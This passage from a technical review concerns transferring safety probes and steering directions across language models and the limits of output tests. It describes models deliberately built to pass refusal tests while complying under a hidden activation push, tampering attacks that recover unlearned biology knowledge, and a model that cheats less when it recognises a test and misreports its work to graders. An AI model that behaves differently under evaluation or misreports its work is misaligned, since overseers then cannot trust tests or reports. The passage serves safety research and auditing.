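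When the labels do cover the task, a new probe needs very few of them. Alpman and Altun found that a transported probe recognised unsafe requests only about as well as a probe trained on 4 or fewer labelled prompts from the target model. On a maths task, the transported probe was about as good as one trained on 57. They conclude that retraining takes few resources and is usually preferable if the developer still has the original texts. Transport is more useful when the developer has deleted those texts or isn't allowed to share them.

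### Shared anchors and layer maps

A rotation works for only one pair of models. To avoid fitting one, a developer can describe each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on a fixed list of anchor prompts. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine similarity between the harmful and harmless activations is −0.45 in both models, because rotation doesn't change angles. Once the developer has run the anchor prompts through a new model, a probe trained on such similarities can be used there without labelled examples from that model.

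Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tried this with 300 anchors and five families of transformers, holding out each family in turn. The average AUROC over ten properties, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment, was 0.93 to 0.96 for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.74 for Gemma.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) joined the activations from all layers before comparing them with the anchors, so they didn't have to decide which layers correspond. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, AUROC for predicting the correct answers fell from 0.89 within a model to 0.73 across models. Probes trained on the target models themselves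 could still detect the correct answers, so the drop came from the transfer.

Another approach is to learn which layers correspond. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, train a small network that predicts each target layer's activations by mixing activations from several source layers and converting the result to the target's coordinates. The mixture for one target layer might be 20% source layer 8, 50% layer 9 and 30% layer 10, and the proportions vary with the prompt. Each pair of models needs its own map. Across 42 ordered pairs of transformers with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mixtures reproduced the target's activations better than any single layer did. The benefit for probes was smaller. A hallucination probe scored an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 with the learned map and 0.65 to 0.66 when layers were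 matched by relative depth.

Sudakov and colleagues also found weaker matches for Gemma. Their study and Kim and Han's both used Gemma 2, whereas Alpman and Altun's rotations worked well in a set of models that included two from Gemma 4. The problem may therefore lie in Gemma 2 or the mapping methods rather than the whole Gemma family.

Transfer is less reliable for properties of the model's own behaviour. Alpman and Altun tried to predict when a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Standard probes trained on the target model reached an AUROC of 0.82, while transported probes reached 0.62, partly because the models often gave in on different prompts. A monitor for deception could have the same problem, since two models may deceive in different situations.

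### Carrying over a steering direction

A detector only has to read the activations, whereas a steering direction has to change what the model does next. Bosco and Srinivasan studied architectures in which layers add their outputs to a running sum that passes through the network. A refusal direction estimated from a layer's output before this addition produced coherent refusals, while one estimated from the running sum mostly produced broken text at the strengths they used. The choice of where to add the direction mattered much less. Developers therefore have to find the right outputs to estimate the direction from in each architecture, such as the attention output in a transformer or the Mamba block's output in Falcon-Mamba.

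This rule may depend partly on steering strength. Arditi and colleagues estimated their directions from the running sum and still induced refusals. In a small test at much lower strengths, Bosco and Srinivasan's running-sum direction cut attack success on Llama from 27.5% to 7.5% without damaging the text.

The main defence added a steering direction, estimated separately for each model, only when a probe flagged the prompt. Against one common type of jailbreak, this cut the success rate from 98% to 5% on Falcon-Mamba, from 98% to 14% on Mistral-7B and from 47.5% to 27.5% on RWKV-6. But the protection came from the probe, because steering did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired. On Falcon-Mamba, both methods stopped every attack. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the model refused 46.3% with steering and 47.5% with the fixed refusal, compared with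 32.5% when unprotected.

A steering direction mapped from Llama reduced attack success on Falcon-Mamba from 97.0% to 28.5%. Falcon-Mamba's own direction protected it more, although the two tests steered at different layers. Steering also requires a model that has learned to refuse. Codestral-Mamba, a code model that rarely refuses, represented harm clearly enough for a probe to reach an AUROC of 1.00, but no steering strength made it refuse before its text broke down.

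Other attempts to steer one model with directions from another have had mixed results. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors between different sizes of Llama 3 and of GPT-2, and the vectors usually worked much like the target model's own. Kim and Han report that refusal rates differed by up to 46 percentage points between strong steering against refusal and strong steering towards it along their shared direction. That figure doesn't show how much steering changes an unmodified model's refusal rate. Alpman and Altun's early attempts to write rotated activations into a target model failed the criteria they had set in advance. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) also found no stable benefit from inserting mapped activations into another model.

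Diffusion language models begin with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, whereas ordinary (autoregressive) models write one token after another. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) adapted Arditi and colleagues' method to find a refusal direction in the diffusion model LLaDA. The direction worked in both English and Chinese, but copying it into the autoregressive model Llama 3 8B had no measurable effect.

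Shnaidman and colleagues didn't fit a map between the models, so their experiment can't establish their conclusion that the two kinds of model represent safety differently. In the two-dimensional example, the source direction (0.6, 0.8) is at right angles to the target's (−0.8, 0.6), so copying it unchanged would fail too, even though the models match perfectly. In real models, Bosco and Srinivasan found a cosine similarity of 0.01 between the unmapped source direction and the target's, which is also nearly a right angle. Fitting a rotation between LLaDA and Llama would be a fairer test.

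### What a developer has to rebuild

| Safeguard | What the developer can reuse | What needs new work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification and output tests | the text, prompts and grading rules | running the tests again |
| Guard classifier that reads only text | the classifier | checking its accuracy on the new model's answers |
| Filtered training data | the filtered data | pretraining |
| Probe | the labelled prompts, or the probe itself with a map | a new probe or map, and a new threshold |
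| Steering direction | the contrasting prompts, or the direction with a map | the choice of layers, site and strength |
| Circuit breaking or TAR | the data and the training procedure | the training itself |

Data filtering carries over relatively well to a new architecture, because the new model normally needs pretraining anyway and the developer can reuse the same filtered text.

None of these studies transferred a trained safeguard such as circuit breaking or TAR, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so without retraining. Matching activations would not be enough to preserve tamper resistance. For example, the toy network with weights 2 and 3 and the one with weights 600 and 0.01 have intermediate values that match perfectly after rescaling, but they respond very differently to fine-tuning.

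The procedures themselves may carry over. Circuit breaking needs activations to compare and weight matrices to adjust, and a state-space model has both. Repeating the training should take little compute for circuit breaking, which took 20 minutes on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter transformer, and far more for TAR, which ran 48,000 simulated steps on eight GPUs. For either method, the developer would also have to find settings that work on the new architecture and then repeat the attacks.

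## Whether tests of outputs can show that a constraint will hold

If a developer sends a model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses all of them, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 1% of requests of this kind. A model that failed on 1% of them would refuse all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. In general, n refusals with no failures put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests takes about 300,000 requests.

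The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the developer wrote 10 requests and reworded each one 30 times, and all versions of a request succeed or fail together, there are only 10 independent results and the limit is 26%. The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 2%.

A test's results apply only to the kinds of prompts it includes, and attackers search for prompts that work rather than choosing them at random. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so nobody can search them all. The worst behaviour found in a test is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce.

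Testing every possible prompt still wouldn't show how a model behaves after someone alters it. The toy networks all compute y = 6x but respond differently to the same change in their intermediate value. Similarly, two students that both matched a model without Korean later learned Korean at very different speeds.

### Models built to pass the tests

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang and colleagues define the audit gap as the difference between a model's safety as measured by passive tests and as measured by intervening on the model. They aim to show that this gap can be large. This is plausible because refusal training can mainly change the first few tokens of a response and leave most of the model's harmful behaviour intact.

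They started from the chat models Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They fine-tuned a copy of each to be openly harmful, and found the direction in which its activations differed from the original's. They then trained a second copy to refuse harmful requests in normal use and answer other requests as the original would, but to comply with harmful requests when someone adds a small fixed vector along that direction at one middle layer. They call the result a dissociated model.

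Each cell in the table gives the figure for the original model and then for the dissociated one.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful requests answered | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Simple jailbreaks that worked | 7%, 0% | 0%, 33% | 20%, 27% |
| Harmful requests answered under an optimised push | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful requests answered under a fixed push | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
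| Steps of harmful fine-tuning to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

On plain requests, the dissociated models looked at least as safe as the originals. A probe trained on an original model's activations separated refusals from harmful answers equally well in that model and its dissociated version.

The optimised push is the best evidence of a hidden weakness. For each prompt, a search program looked for a change to the activations that would make the model comply. The change could be no larger than the vector used in training, and the program wasn't given that vector's direction. Random changes of the same size made the model comply on at most 12% of prompts. The fixed push is weaker evidence, because it uses the same direction that Jiang and colleagues used to train the models to comply.

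Fine-tuning on harmful data also broke the dissociated models sooner, even when the data came from a source not used to build them. With that data, the Gemma model took 13 steps instead of 20, and the other two took 5 instead of 12 and 18. But the original models were fragile too. Each step used four examples, so even the most resistant original lost its refusals within about 100 examples. The difference between 20 examples and 100 hardly matters to someone who has downloaded the weights.

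The claim that output tests couldn't distinguish the models is weaker for Llama. Simple jailbreaks worked on 5 of 15 prompts against the dissociated Llama and on none against the original. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to chance, because the paired test gives p = 0.0625 and the difference ran the other way for Gemma. But when two models differ on only five prompts, 0.0625 is the lowest p-value the test can give. A larger set of prompts might well have settled the question. They also ran an automatic search for text to add to the prompt, which succeeded on 52% of 25 requests against the dissociated Llama and 16% against the original. A more thorough output test would have detected the dissociated Llama, although this search also uses the model's gradients. They didn't run the search on the other two models.

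The result for the probe is also narrow, because the probe averaged activations over the model's answer, and a refusal looks much the same in either model. At the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, the dissociated models' activations in the middle layers already almost matched those of the openly harmful models. When Jiang and colleagues copied the activations from one of these layers into the original models, the originals complied with 17% (Gemma), 55% (Llama) and 43% (Qwen) of harmful requests. A probe on that token might have detected something, but an outside auditor wouldn't have the openly harmful model that Jiang and colleagues used to find the direction.

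### Five released models

These experiments prove that a model can pass ordinary tests and still be easy to push into harmful behaviour. They don't show that normal training produces such models, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim it does. To look for the weakness elsewhere, the researchers applied optimised and fixed pushes to five public models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, testing each on 60 harmful requests. The fixed push here went against the model's own refusal direction.

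| Model | No push | Optimised push | Random push | Fixed push | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin (Llama 3 8B without refusals) | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen2.5 7B showed a statistically clear effect, complying with 16 requests under the fixed push and 8 under the random one. None of these results resembles those of the dissociated models. Five models are too few to estimate how common the weakness is, and an observed rate of 0 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%.

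The audit's result also depends on the size and type of the push. Arditi and colleagues stopped chat models from refusing by erasing the refusal direction completely, whereas the push here was 6% of the typical length of an activation vector. The model with circuit breaking resisted every push, but this audit didn't include fine-tuning attacks like those Hossain and colleagues collected in TamperBench. An auditor who intervened only on activations could approve an open-weight model that fine-tuning would soon make harmful.

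### Tampering as a method of testing

Jiang and colleagues recommend adding three tests to the usual ones: how soon harmful fine-tuning breaks a model, whether small optimised changes to its activations break it, and how it responds to steering at a few middle layers. Random changes to the activations are an essential control, because without them an auditor might mistake a model that breaks under any disturbance for one with a specific hidden weakness.

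Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to the engineering practice of designing buildings to withstand loads several times greater than they will normally bear. For an open-weight model, these tests measure a threat the model will face. Che and colleagues also wanted to know whether the tests can help a developer anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each. Adding a published TAR model brought the total to 65. They tried to recover the lost biology knowledge with five attacks that changed the prompt and six that tampered with the model. The table gives the accuracy on WMDP's biology questions of the best version from some of the methods. Guessing gives 25%.

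| Unlearning method | Before attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A developer who tested only with prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking and representation noising had almost eliminated the knowledge. Tampering brought most of it back. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. TAR resisted tampering best, but its model scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation quality, compared with 7.8 for the original.

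Models that were more vulnerable to fine-tuning or changes to their activations also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what an unforeseen prompt might achieve. If fine-tuning raises accuracy only from 28% to 36%, a new jailbreak will probably not raise it to 60%.

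The estimate is less useful for ranking safeguards. Circuit breaking did better than RMU against prompts (28% and 34%) but worse against tampering (66% and 57%). Che and colleagues also found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in which attacks worked on which models. The largest factor seemed to separate harmful fine-tuning from all the other attacks, which suggests that fine-tuning partly measures a different kind of weakness.

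The estimate also isn't guaranteed to be cautious, because on the model with no unlearning, the best prompt attack did slightly better than the best tampering attack. The defences weren't trained against the five prompt attacks, but researchers already knew all five, and a new attack could behave differently. The unlearning experiments also used only one base model and one subject.

### What an auditor needs

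Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks needed fewer passes through the model than the leading prompt attacks did, so computation isn't the main obstacle to using them as tests. Tampering can use the gradient directly to change weights or activations, while a search over prompts has to try many combinations of tokens.

Tests that fine-tune a model or change its activations need access that is harder to get than access to its outputs. Anyone can run them on an open-weight model, but an outside auditor of a hosted model needs the weights, a developer willing to run the tests or, for some tests, a fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning tests also require harmful training data and produce a harmful model, which the auditor has to keep secure. Changing activations avoids both problems because it requires no harmful answers to train on and leaves the weights unchanged.

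The auditor must also decide how much tampering a model should withstand. A random disturbance four times the usual size made the dissociated Qwen model comply with up to 92% of harmful requests, so a large enough disturbance can break a model without revealing anything specific about it. Jiang and colleagues could compare each dissociated model with a safe original, but an auditor of a new model usually has no safe version to compare it with.

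### When a model recognises the test

All output tests depend on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this doubtful. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and sometimes told the testers so. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

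Let q be the share of test items that a model recognises, f₁ its failure rate on those and f₀ its failure rate on the rest. The test then measures

q · f₁ + (1 − q) · f₀.

Let f₀ be the rate at which a model breaks the constraint when it does not recognise a test, and f₁ the rate when it does. In real use there is no test to recognise, so the rate is closer to f₀. If f₁ and f₀ are equal, recognising the test does not bias the estimate. If they differ, adding more prompts makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

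An experiment from November suggests how much a model's behaviour could change when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 recognised 90% of the items in a test, and cheated on 7% of those and 34% of the rest, the test would measure a cheating rate of 9.7%, compared with 34% on tasks the model did not recognise as tests.

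The experiment took a couple of days, the comparison used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have read the added line as a hint to behave well. The 34% figure may be too low if the model sometimes suspected a test without being told.

The same work exposed another weakness of output tests. Fable 5.2 hardly ever appeared to cheat on most of peralice's other tasks. Where the graders did report cheating, closer inspection showed that they were right, because the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code. Its own account of its work had made the graders look mistaken.

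GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz sees this as a sign of decline, since he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in all settings, and advised readers to consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

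Developers can look for awareness of being tested in a model's writing and in its activations. OpenAI tracks "metagaming" in what models write, meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, but warns that models may stop stating such reasoning legibly. Anthropic examined models' internal states during its automated audits and found signs that treating the situation as a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

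The goal is a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. A model could recognise every test and still be invariant. A developer can check for invariance by comparing the model's outputs on the same tasks with and without a cue that they are a test, as peralice did, although tasks that look artificial even without the cue make a poor baseline.

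### Why output tests are still needed

Defenders of behavioural testing can point out that interventions don't replace output tests. Jiang and colleagues judged every push by what the model wrote afterwards, and Che and colleagues counted correct answers or graded replies. Their results therefore depend on the choice of prompts and the accuracy of the judge, as those of any output test do.

One of Jiang and colleagues' own measures illustrates the point. The Latent Vulnerability Score divides the loss of safety by the size of the push δ:

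score = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / log(1 + ‖δ‖),

where S rates how harmless an answer is, y is the normal answer and y′ the answer under the push. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) If S falls from 0.9 to 0.3 under a push of length 2, the score is 0.6/1.10, or about 0.55. The dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals at the layer where the weakness was trained. But an openly harmful model scores near zero, because it has no safety left to lose. Without an ordinary output test, an auditor could mistake it for the most robust of the three.

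They also argue that it matters who can intervene. Users of a hosted model can't add vectors to its activations, and they can't change its weights unless the company sells fine-tuning. If the safeguard only has to withstand prompts, failing a test that no user could reproduce isn't by itself a reason to withhold the model from users. Requiring every hosted model to withstand harmful fine-tuning would also rule out almost all current models.

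This is a good reason to set different standards for hosted and open-weight models, but tampering tests still matter for hosted ones. Weights can leak, and the company's own later fine-tuning may weaken refusals. The dissociated Llama was also easier to attack through prompts, so users may be able to exploit a weakness inside a model without access to its weights.

Output tests can find faults that safeguards hide, if the developer lets outsiders test the model without those safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of several versions of the model between 26 October and 13 November, some with safeguards switched off. An early version without the external biological classifiers rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused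 all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so SecureBio would have missed the fault if OpenAI had let it test only the finished product.
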